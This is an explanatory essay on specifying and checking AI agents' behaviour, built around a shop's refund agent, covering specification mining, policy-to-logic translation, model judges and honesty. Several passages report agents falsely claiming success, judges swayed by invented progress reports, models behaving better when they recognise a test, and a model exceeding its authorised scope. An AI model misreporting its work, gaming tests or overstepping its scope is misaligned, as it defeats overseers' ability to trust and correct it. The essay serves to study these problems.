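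| Sample | 400 complaints drawn at random, 60 failures, none excluded | Someone leaves out the awkward cases |
| Dependence | One complaint per customer, with the agent's memory reset each time | Ten messages from one angry customer count as ten results |
| Confidence | 95 percent, with the sample size fixed in advance | Someone stops the count on a good day |
| Expiry | Three months, or any change to the model, tools or returns policy, or a drift alarm | The figure outlives the agent it describes |

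With an upper bound of 18 percent, the owner can decide how many staff to keep for follow-up calls. The owner can also compare the agent with the people who did the job before, if someone measured them in the same way. The bound does not guarantee anything to an individual customer.

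## Can a specification be learned from watching an agent?

So far, the shop's owner has had to think of every property. Software engineers have long tried to extract candidate properties from records of a program's behaviour, a practice called specification mining. A shop with thousands of recorded conversations could try this with its agent.

### From likely invariants to automata

Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues developed around 2000, is the best-known early tool. It records the values of a program's variables at chosen points and tests a fixed list of simple formulas on them, such as *x* > 0 or *x* ≤ *y*. It discards every formula that fails in any run and reports the rest as "likely invariants" if they are unlikely to hold by chance. Given the shop's payment records, such a tool might report that a refund is always positive, never exceeds the price paid and never exceeds 140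 dollars. The last holds only because the most expensive item returned so far is the 140-dollar kettle.

Properties about the order of events need a different form, usually a finite automaton, which is a set of states joined by labelled transitions. It accepts a sequence of events if some path from the start carries the same labels in the same order. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that correct examples alone are not generally enough to identify the automaton that produced them, because no correct example can rule out an automaton that accepts every possible sequence.

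Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987) avoids the problem by using queries to check whether particular sequences are valid and whether a proposed automaton is right, but this isn't possible with only a log. Methods that work from logs need a rule for when two states count as the same. K-Tails (1972) merges states if the same continuations of length *k* follow both, and Alergia (1994) merges them if their continuations occur with similar frequencies.

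### An automaton from three conversations

For an agent, mining has four steps: record traces, map each event to a symbol from a small alphabet, merge equivalent states, and test the result on traces that played no part in building it. Suppose the shop records these three:

```
1  find_order, request_approval, refund, send_message                  (140 dollars)
2  send_message, find_order, request_approval, refund, send_message    (140 dollars)
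3  find_order, refund, send_message                                    (60 dollars)
```

The alphabet here is the four tool names, so the automaton never receives the amounts. The traces first go into a prefix tree, in which they share a path until they differ. This tree has 12 states. The simplest merging rule treats all states reached by the same tool as one, which leaves five:

| Last event | Events the automaton allows next |
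|---|---|
| none (start) | `find_order`, `send_message` |
| `find_order` | `request_approval`, `refund` |
| `request_approval` | `refund` |
| `refund` | `send_message` |
| `send_message` | `find_order` |

The automaton accepts a new trace in which the agent writes to the customer, looks up the order, pays and writes again. No recorded trace has that sequence, but each pair of adjacent events in it appears somewhere in the record. The automaton rejects a trace with two refunds in a row.

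The automaton accepts only four of the 256 possible sequences of four events, but two of those four contain a refund without approval. Because a refund directly follows a look-up in the 60-dollar case, the automaton allows that order, and so it also accepts an unapproved refund of 140 dollars.

The owner can prevent this by using separate symbols for refunds up to 100 dollars and refunds above 100. The automaton then has no transition from a look-up to a large refund. But the owner must already know the 100-dollar limit to choose those symbols, and that limit is most of the rule that mining was supposed to find. The automaton also doesn't add up amounts, so it still accepts two 70-dollar refunds on one order if the agent writes to the customer and looks up the order between them.

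### One automaton for four models

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) applied the same merging rule to twelve public datasets covering coding, web browsing, desktop software and customer service. The alphabets had 6 to 42 symbols, so the automata had 7 to 43 states. Fitness, the share of a trace's events that the automaton can follow, was 0.997 or higher on held-out traces.

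Three of the datasets came from tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench with airline, retail and telecom tasks. They contain traces from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each domain, one automaton built from all four models' traces had a fitness of 1.000 on each model's traces. Cho and colleagues infer that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's behaviour more than the model does.

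The perfect score is weak evidence for this, since an automaton built from all four models' traces will fit each of them. A better test is to build the automaton from one model's traces and replay another's on it. Average fitness in that test was 0.962 for airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so the models share most of their transitions. Some of that agreement comes from the surrounding software. In the airline tasks, for example, only the customer's reply can follow a message from the agent.

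High fitness is also easy to get. The results of different methods on the airline traces show why it can't be the only measure:

| Method | States | Fitness on new traces |
|---|---|---|
| EDSM, which merged everything | 1 | 1.000 |
| Merging by last event | 18 | 1.000 |
| Alergia | 23 | 0.999 |
| k-Tails, *k* = 1 | 38 | 0.973 |
| k-Tails, *k* = 2 | 732 | 0.773 |

The one-state automaton accepts any sequence, whereas the automaton that k-Tails learns with *k* = 2 fits its training traces so closely that it cannot follow many new ones.

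Cho and colleagues therefore also measured precision, meaning how many invalid traces the automaton rejects. Their automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 percent of shuffled traces. But the shop's five-state automaton also rejects over 98 percent of random four-event sequences, and it still allows unapproved refunds. Small changes to real traces are a harder test. On tau2-bench, the automata rejected 90 to 96 percent of traces with one extra event. When one event was missing, they rejected only 80 percent of traces in retail, 77 percent in airline and 61 percent in telecom. Some of these misses are harmless, since a trace without its last event is still a valid beginning, but the missing event can also be a skipped approval.

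The automata capture stable patterns of which events follow which, but they permit too much to serve as specifications of correct work. On tau2-bench, successful and failed runs produced the same automaton, and fitness predicted failure no better than chance. How often a run visited each state was more informative. A classifier that combined these frequencies with message lengths and error rates ranked a failed telecom run as riskier than a successful one 94 percent of the time. That could help the shop decide which conversations to review, but it doesn't give the agent a rule to follow.

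### States that every successful run visits

Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, look for the steps a run needs to succeed. Their method merges 2 to 10 traces that someone has judged correct into a graph. It then keeps the states that dominate the end state, meaning those that every path from start to end passes through. A new run passes if it visits all of these states in order and finishes in the right end state, even if it takes extra steps.

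If the opening and final messages are treated as different states, the essential steps in the shop's three traces are the look-up, the refund and the final message. Approval counts as optional because the 60-dollar refund didn't need it. If the owner had supplied only the first two traces, approval would have counted as essential, and the method would have marked every correct small refund as a failure.

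This method has roughly the opposite weakness to merging by last event. It catches a missing essential step but ignores extra steps, so a run in which the agent pays the refund twice would pass.

The evidence for this method comes from one synthetic case, in which an agent tested an extension for the code editor VS Code. The states were screenshots, and a language model decided whether two of them showed the same thing when this was unclear. After training on 3 traces, the method classified all 25 test traces correctly as passing or failing, while the agent's own reports of success were right 82 percent of the time. Even if the 25 traces were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to 11 percent at 95 percent confidence. They were less varied than 25 independent traces would be, since 11 of the 14 failures had the same cause, a missing extension. The method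 was also worse at explaining failures than at detecting them. It identified 8 of the 11 caused by the product but only 1 of the 3 caused by the agent.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the alphabet. The model proposes categories for the agent's actions and the responses to them, merges categories that mean the same thing, and labels every step. The Alergia algorithm then learns a Markov chain from the labelled traces. The researchers recorded 20 runs by a security-testing agent on each of 12 practice machines.

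To show that the chains contain useful knowledge, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used them to advise smaller models one step at a time. One model's successes rose from 1 to 23 in 60 runs, and another's from 3 to 17. When the second model instead received a list of the most common successful steps, it succeeded only once. These results show that the chains describe ways to succeed, but their value as specifications is unknown because the researchers don't report how well the chains fit new traces or how many wrong traces the chains reject.

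### What the agent did and what it should do

A mined rule describes what the agent did, which may have been wrong. If the agent misreads a type of complaint the same way every time, as coding agents often misread bug reports, mining will turn the mistake into an especially clear rule.

Rare events cause trouble whether or not they appear in the record. If the agent skips an approval in one conversation out of 200, a record of 100 conversations may well contain no example. The mined rule would then correctly require approval, but the owner might wrongly conclude that the agent always asks for it. A rare, unforeseen kind of failure may have no symbol in the alphabet. Legitimate rare events can also be missing from the record, and the rule will then reject them.

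Learned specifications improve slowly with more data. Cho and colleagues calculate that about 693 traces would be enough to observe all 51 transitions of a coding agent with 95 percent confidence, if each transition occurs in at least 1 percent of traces. If the rarest occurs in one trace in a thousand, their formula gives about 6,900 traces. They also remove any transition that occurs only once, unless it is the only way out of a state. An unapproved large refund would therefore be removed from the automaton if it happened once in the record, but a second occurrence would be enough for it to count as normal.

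The usual reply is that mined rules are only candidates, which people then accept or reject. From the three traces, a tool might propose that:

- the agent looks up an order before it refunds it;
- the agent writes to the customer after every refund;
- every conversation includes a refund.

An owner would probably accept the first two and reject the third, because it would force the agent to pay unjustified claims. Judging such a list is easier than writing one, and it may remind the owner of a rule that seemed too obvious to write down. The reply works only if someone reads the list carefully, and people tend to skim a long list, as they do a stream of approval requests. Rejecting bad rules also doesn't add missing ones. ProbGuard, the monitor based on Markov chains, avoids part of the problem because an expert decides which states are unsafe and the traces are used only to estimate the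 probabilities.

Dantas and colleagues describe automated mining of safety rules, whether from demonstrations or from regulations, as still at an early stage.

### Translating a written policy into logic

The shop also has a returns policy, which already states what the agent should do. A language model can translate such text into logic. Dantas and colleagues found that the resulting formulas are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning, and the primary studies report large gaps:

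- *Planetarium* (2024) tests translation into PDDL, a language for planning problems, in three simple domains such as stacking blocks.
- *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system that translates into linear temporal logic and repairs malformed output.
- *LTLGuard* (2026) does the same for small models, using grammar rules and relevant examples.

| Study | Translator | Well formed | Right in meaning |
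|---|---|---|---|
| *Planetarium* | GPT-4o | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | The study's own system | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B alone | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B with the study's tools | 92.8% | 38.5% |

The tasks differ, so rows from different studies aren't comparable, and the models are old or small. Larger models can do much better. In *LTLGuard*, Qwen2.5-14B reached 78.6 percent. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found current models accurate enough to be useful in practice, especially when a requirement had a clear trigger, response and time scope. Every model in the study perfectly translated one requirement that the researchers had rated as hard.

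The remaining errors can be hard to spot. In the same study, models often reversed if-then statements. In the shop example, this mistake would turn "every large refund needs an earlier approval" into "every approval needs an earlier large refund", which permits unapproved refunds and forbids the correct procedure. Under another requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. Many formulas covered only one of these two rules.

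*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) gives an example of a time limit attached to the wrong operator. If the shop's policy requires a confirmation within ten minutes of a refund, the two formulas would be

G(*refund* → F[0,10] *confirm*)  and  G[0,10](*refund* → F *confirm*)

The first is correct. The second applies only to refunds in the first ten minutes of the record and sets no deadline for confirming them.

Work on agents' policies therefore keeps people involved. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted rules in the proof language Lean from the tau2-bench policies, and people reviewed and corrected them. The final 45 rules covered 43 tools, but only the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. Two were stricter than the original text.

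*NOMOS* (2026) also compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, but measures violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. Using the compiled rules for both would have hidden failures caused by mistranslated rules. The hand-written rules also needed correction, and the researchers added two of the 11 retail rules only after an audit.

### How to test a specification

Whether a rule comes from traces, from a policy or from the owner, someone can test it before relying on it.

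One way to test a specification is to compare it with the policy it came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) splits a policy into numbered requirements and links each one to the rules that implement it. The links show which requirements no rule covers and which rules have no basis in the policy. The method then compares the rules' verdicts on recorded runs with those of a language model that reads the original policy, and someone has to resolve each disagreement. This finds many errors, but agreement shows only that the rules match one model's reading of the policy on the recorded runs.

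*SCP-NL2TL* uses a model to translate the formula back into ordinary language, then scores how well the translation matches the original sentence. The formula with the misplaced time limit scored 40 out of 100 for its time constraints, so the system withheld it.

A vacuity test checks for rules that hold only because they never apply, like the empty one in Moon and Varshney's experiment. The owner can run one by replacing the rule's requirement with an impossible one, such as "every large refund needs an approval from the year 1800". If logs that contain large refunds still pass, the rule isn't being applied to them, perhaps because the refund tool's name is wrong in the rule.

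A formula can pass such tests and still have the wrong meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86.2 percent of all outputs were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 27.8 percent had the right meaning, so at least two thirds of the formulas that passed these checks were wrong.

Small examples can expose a specification that is too weak. Swamy and Lahiri, in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, studied a library of textbook algorithms that AI agents had written and proved correct. For each algorithm, an agent took a tiny input, such as a list of three numbers, and tried to prove from the specification alone that the output must be correct. This revealed gaps in the specifications of 8 algorithms. The one for a hash table, a structure for storing and finding data, didn't state when an insertion may fail, so a table that refused every insertion would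 have satisfied it. Another, for finding the shortest network that connects a set of points, allowed wrong answers.

The other 44 specifications seemed precise enough, but Swamy and Lahiri warn that small tests can miss gaps. An agent that writes both the specification and the tests might also tailor one to the other, so they suggest having separate agents write them.

The owner can also take a correct run, break it on purpose and check that the rule rejects the result. The set should include some correct runs, because a rule that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. For the approval rule, it might look like this:

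| Run | Original rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| 140 dollars paid after approval of 140 (correct) | accepts | accepts |
| 140 dollars paid without approval | rejects | rejects |
| 140 dollars paid, approval afterwards | rejects | rejects |
| 410 dollars paid after approval of 140 | accepts | rejects |
| Two refunds of 70 dollars without approval | accepts | rejects |
| 90 dollars paid on an order that cost 40 | accepts | accepts |

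The last row shows that the corrected rule ignores the price of the order. The missing condition is that a refund never exceeds the price paid. A tool like Daikon could have proposed this condition from the payment records, but the owner still has to decide whether to adopt it, since the shop may sometimes want to refund return postage as well.

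## Why are honesty, intent and values so hard to specify?

A set of deliberately broken runs can expose a weak approval rule because everyone agrees which payments are wrong. The shop's owner can't build such a set for the honesty property, "the agent never misleads", without first deciding which messages mislead. Many owners also want the agent to stay within the scope they gave it, and that property has the same problem.

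Both properties are hard to specify for three reasons. People disagree about how to define them, the record of what an agent said and did doesn't show for certain whether it has them, and the agent may show them more or less often in use than in tests. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. Even with a clear definition of "misleading", the owner couldn't see what the agent had judged to be true, and even a perfect lie detector wouldn't show how often the agent will lie next month.

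### No agreed predicate

A message might count as misleading if it states something false, if it contradicts information the agent had, or if it leaves the customer with a false belief. These definitions often disagree:

| What happens | States something false | Contradicts the agent's information | Leaves a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment fails, the agent receives the error, and it writes "We have refunded you" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
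| The payment fails, the tool reports success, and the agent writes the same message | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent offers a refund and leaves out that the policy also allows a replacement | No | No | Yes |
| The agent types order 4417 instead of 4471, and the customer spots the slip | Yes | Yes | No |

People usually also care about intent, and would excuse the typing error. Intent can be defined without referring to a mind, by saying that the agent intended the false belief if it would have written something else had the message not produced that belief. Checking this, like checking the same-order property, requires comparing runs. The log contains only the message the agent wrote, so a tester would have to construct the other run.

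Scope is no clearer. Suppose the owner asks the agent to resolve the complaint about order 4471, and the agent looks up the customer's earlier orders to check for frequent refund claims. The lookup is within scope if scope means the tools the agent may use, but not if it means only the actions the task requires. If scope means whatever the owner would have approved, the answer depends on the owner.

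Software can enforce a list of permitted tools and arguments, as the refund monitor does. The rest of the scope property is the agent's disposition to refrain from unauthorised actions that its tools allow. Developers have trouble with this too. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

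### How reliable are model judges?

When nobody can write a rule for a program to apply, testers often ask a language model to judge the trace. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for agents that use websites. Six experts labelled 1,302 traces, recording whether each run succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether the agent got stuck in a loop. Where two experts labelled the same traces, they agreed on success 89.3 percent of the time. Twelve model judges then gave their verdicts.

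No judge reached a precision of 70 percent, so more than 30 percent of the runs that each one accepted had in fact failed. The benchmarks' rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8 percent, but they accepted only 55.9 percent of the successful runs, while the most precise judge accepted 83.1 percent. The rules were therefore closer to being sound than the judge was, but further from being complete. One rule required the name of a national park alone, so it rejected a full sentence that named the right park.

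These errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, the experts counted 42.3 percent of GPT-4o's runs as successful and 33.3 percent of Qwen2.5-VL's. But both the rules and a GPT-4o judge scored Qwen2.5-VL higher.

The question about side effects is close to the scope property, and GPT-4o mini answered it very badly. The experts agreed with only about 7 percent of its flags, so an owner would have to review about 14 flagged runs to find one real case. Part of the reason may be that side effects are rare. If they occurred in 2 percent of runs, a judge that caught 71 percent of them and wrongly flagged 19 percent of the other runs would also be right about only 7 percent of the runs it flagged.

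Those judges date from early 2025. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested newer ones in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* These judges read a trace and a written policy, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving its exceptions to the front, and required three annotators to agree that each new version was equivalent. They then measured the share of verdicts that changed and subtracted the share that changed when they reran the identical prompt. In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change some verdicts.

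| Judge | Changes when the same prompt runs again | Extra changes after equivalent rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones, but their averages don't support this. Changing the policy altered at least four times as many verdicts as rewording it did, and all but one of those verdicts went from unsafe to safe, as they should. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, showed no extra changes. They still rate it "fragile" because 31 percent of its changed verdicts concerned clear cases under an equivalent policy. But a judge that gives different verdicts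 on 6.3 percent of repeated prompts will produce such changes by chance. Its main weakness is noise, which a majority vote over several runs should reduce.

The last column matters more for honesty. Differences such as "must not" versus "should avoid" decided between 32 and 71 percent of the verdicts, so two owners with the same agent and the same judge could report very different rates of misconduct. The effect on ordinary traces is probably smaller, because half of the cases that Weng and colleagues sampled from one benchmark were ones where strict and lenient human labels differ, and such cases make up only about a tenth of that benchmark. Still, however much the judge improves, the owner has to decide how strict to be.

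### Judges that believe the agent

Another weakness is that judges tend to accept the agent's own account. In one trace that Lù and colleagues examined, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured this effect in 800 traces of web tasks by rewriting the agent's reasoning text. The agent's actions and the screenshots stayed the same, so only the text could account for a different verdict. Nine models judged both versions. With GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V as judges, invented reports of progress raised the share of failed runs that passed by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident tone, with no new claims, typically added 5 to 10 points. With the more robust o4-mini, the share of failed runs that passed still rose by 7.5 points, which more than doubled the judge's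 error rate.

Warning the judge not to trust the reasoning helped only partly, cutting the increase for GPT-4o from 27 to 18 points. Hiding the reasoning from the judge is a more thorough remedy. This doesn't make it harder to check whether a refund went out, because the judge can use the payment record. But when the judge has to decide whether the agent was honest, the hidden reasoning may be the only recorded evidence of what the agent had judged to be true.

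### Reading the reasoning, or the model itself

If an agent writes "the payment failed, but I will tell the customer it went through" in its reasoning, the owner has strong evidence of dishonesty. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence of honesty. *Gaming the Judge* cites research in which models' written reasoning was a justification after the fact, and other work in which models learned to leave their misconduct out of it. Moon and Varshney add that no current method is good at making a model's written reasoning match its internal computation.

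Interpretability research tries to bypass the text by reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A common tool is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict some fact about the model. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to predict which outcomes a model would prefer. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as a statistical model fitted directly to the larger models' choices. A model's activations therefore contain at least some information about how it ranks outcomes.

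The shop's record doesn't show whether a model represents its own statement as false, but a probe of the model's activations could. To build one, researchers need examples in which they know the model is lying, and the probe then has to work on lies unlike those examples. A shop that rents its model can't see the activations, so the provider would have to run the probe. Moon and Varshney place interpretability in the weakest of three classes of assurance, the one that covers only the inputs someone has tested. Richard and colleagues note that developers can't yet interpret the internal mechanisms of their most capable models, and so mainly observe how the models behave on selected inputs. An imperfect probe could still be useful if it caught a known share of lies, because the owner could widen a probabilistic bound to allow for the ones it missed.

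### Do models have stable values?

If an agent had a stable disposition towards honesty, the owner could measure it in one setting and expect it in another. Researchers disagree about whether language models have stable values of this kind.

Mazeika and colleagues presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and required the model to choose one. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of outcome *i* varies around a mean *μᵢ* with variance *σᵢ*², and the probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

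P(1 over 2) = Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76 percent of the time. A good fit means that one ranking explains most of the choices.

The fit improved with model size, and preferences became more transitive. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rankings also changed little when the questions appeared in other languages or with different labels. Some of the implied values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

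Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the answer format can greatly affect models' answers. They gave five models survey questions about social values and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the full text. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between different countries' average answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o, which favoured some countries when the scale had no neutral option but chose "no preference" for every pair when it had one.

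The two results are compatible because Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's answers are consistent with each other when it has to choose, while Khan and colleagues measured whether its answers stay the same when the question is asked differently. The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o has no preference, since its training may have taught it that neutrality is the acceptable reply. Sensitivity to format is still a problem for an owner, because customers don't phrase their questions like a survey.

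Work on newer models has sharpened the dispute. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the earlier outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should prefer a stronger version at least as often. They compared each of the seven versions with 30 other statements and counted how often the win rate never fell from one version to the next:

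| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Contrary to the earlier finding, coherence did not rise steadily with model size, and letting a model reason made more difference than using a larger one. The models' preferences still look imperfect rather than random, because the test is strict and counts one small dip anywhere in the series as a failure. If dips at the six steps were independent, a score of 74.3 percent would mean the win rate fell at only about one step in 20.

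Even coherent preferences may not affect conduct. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate texts. They told the model that if its work was the best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low. Other models compared the work done for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes without knowing which was which.

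Work for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because their work won 76.8 percent when they were directly urged to try hard. They also responded to the text about funding, since work for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5 percent against work with no cause attached. So a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highest.

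The tasks a model chooses may reveal more about its values than the sentences it chooses. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had twenty models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose, and found some preferences that the models share. But a stable preference for one task over another doesn't show that a model will never mislead a customer. An agent's consistent claim to value honesty is also weak evidence about what it will write when a payment fails. The owner needs to observe the agent in that situation.

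### Agents that recognise a test

Observing an agent can also mislead, because it may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a joint study of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that a user needs. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written set of rules against such conduct, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. However, the models often mentioned in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. When the researchers varied how much of this awareness the reasoning contained, the models took fewer covert actions as awareness increased. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that awareness of the test explained part of the improvement.

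A simple calculation shows how far this can mislead. Let *s* be the share of test runs that the agent recognises, *a* its violation rate in those runs, and *b* its rate when it believes the situation is real. The test then measures

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

Suppose the agent recognises 90 percent of tests, misleads in 0.1 percent of the runs it recognises as tests, and misleads in 5 percent of all other runs. The misleading rate will be about 0.6 percent in tests but 5 percent for customers. Running more tests won't remove this difference. Goal drift can also make an agent behave differently in tests and in use, but it takes time to develop, whereas test awareness can distort the first measurement.

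The owner can make tests more realistic by replaying real complaints, although an agent may still notice that an order number doesn't exist. Auditing a random sample of real conversations avoids most of this problem because there is no test to recognise, but any misleading message in the sample has already reached a customer.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some people argue that nobody could ever verify such properties, citing a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

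Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the one about the refund monitor. It also depends on programs that can take inputs and use memory without limit. A fixed model with a bounded context window has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle a computer could check them all. In practice there are too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of 1,000 tokens. Clever methods can sometimes reduce the computation needed by ruling out many inputs at once. An agent that can store files and run indefinitely comes closer to the conditions of the theorem, which is another reason to limit its steps and memory. Both the theorem and these methods apply to well-defined properties, so they don't help with honesty until someone defines it precisely.

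A more relevant argument comes from Wolf and colleagues' *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component, with a small weight *α* on the bad one. A prompt then acts as evidence about which component is writing. In a simplified version of their argument, each sentence of the prompt is *r* times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After *n* such sentences, the odds in favour of the bad component are

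(*α* / (1 − *α*)) × *r*ⁿ

If *α* is 0.001 and *r* is 3, the probability of the bad component rises from 0.1 percent to 69 percent after seven sentences and 98 percent after ten. If training cut *α* to a thousandth of its value, an attacker would need only six or seven more sentences. Unless training removes the behaviour completely, a long enough prompt can bring it back.

This is a good reason not to rely on training alone against attackers, but it depends on the assumptions. Real models may not behave like such a mixture, and further sentences may stop adding evidence. The argument also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not that ordinary customers will write it, so the rate at which the agent misleads them could still be bounded. Limiting input length also weakens the attack. With five sentences, the probability in the example stays below 20 percent. The result concerns only what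 the model writes, so software outside the model can still refuse a payment, whatever the prompt.

### Narrow properties in place of broad ones

The owner can make progress by specifying particular ways of misleading. One candidate is that the agent never states a refund that was not made. In the notation of the refund monitor, for every order *o* and amount *m*:

G(*says_refunded*(*o*, *m*) → O *paid*(*o*, *m*))

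The payment record settles the right-hand side, but the left-hand side is harder if the agent writes freely, because something has to extract the claim from the message. A model can do this, and the task is much easier than judging honesty. It only has to determine whether the message says that a refund has been paid, on which order and for how much. Two people would rarely disagree, so the owner can check the model against a few hundred labelled messages. An ordinary program then compares the claim with the payment record and holds back the message if they differ.

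The owner can add similar rules for other facts on record. The agent may say that a supervisor approved something only if the approval log shows it, and may give a delivery date only if it matches the carrier's. To limit the agent's scope, software can refuse to look up any order that doesn't belong to the customer in the conversation. The agent could still search that customer's past orders needlessly, but not anyone else's.

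These rules still miss the agent that offers a refund without mentioning the replacement, because everything it says is true. The owner could also require every offer to list all the remedies the policy allows, but there will always be other omissions that nobody has thought of.

The owner can measure how much the rules miss. Suppose staff read 300 randomly chosen conversations from real use, apply one written definition of misleading, and find 20 that mislead. The rules would have caught 14 of them and missed six, or 2 percent of the sample. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate of such misses is just under 4 percent. This bound has the usual limits, and the use of the rules may also make it out of date. If the owner keeps adjusting the agent until it passes the rules, a growing share of the remaining misleading messages will be of kinds the rules don't cover, so staff would need to draw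 a new sample after each adjustment.
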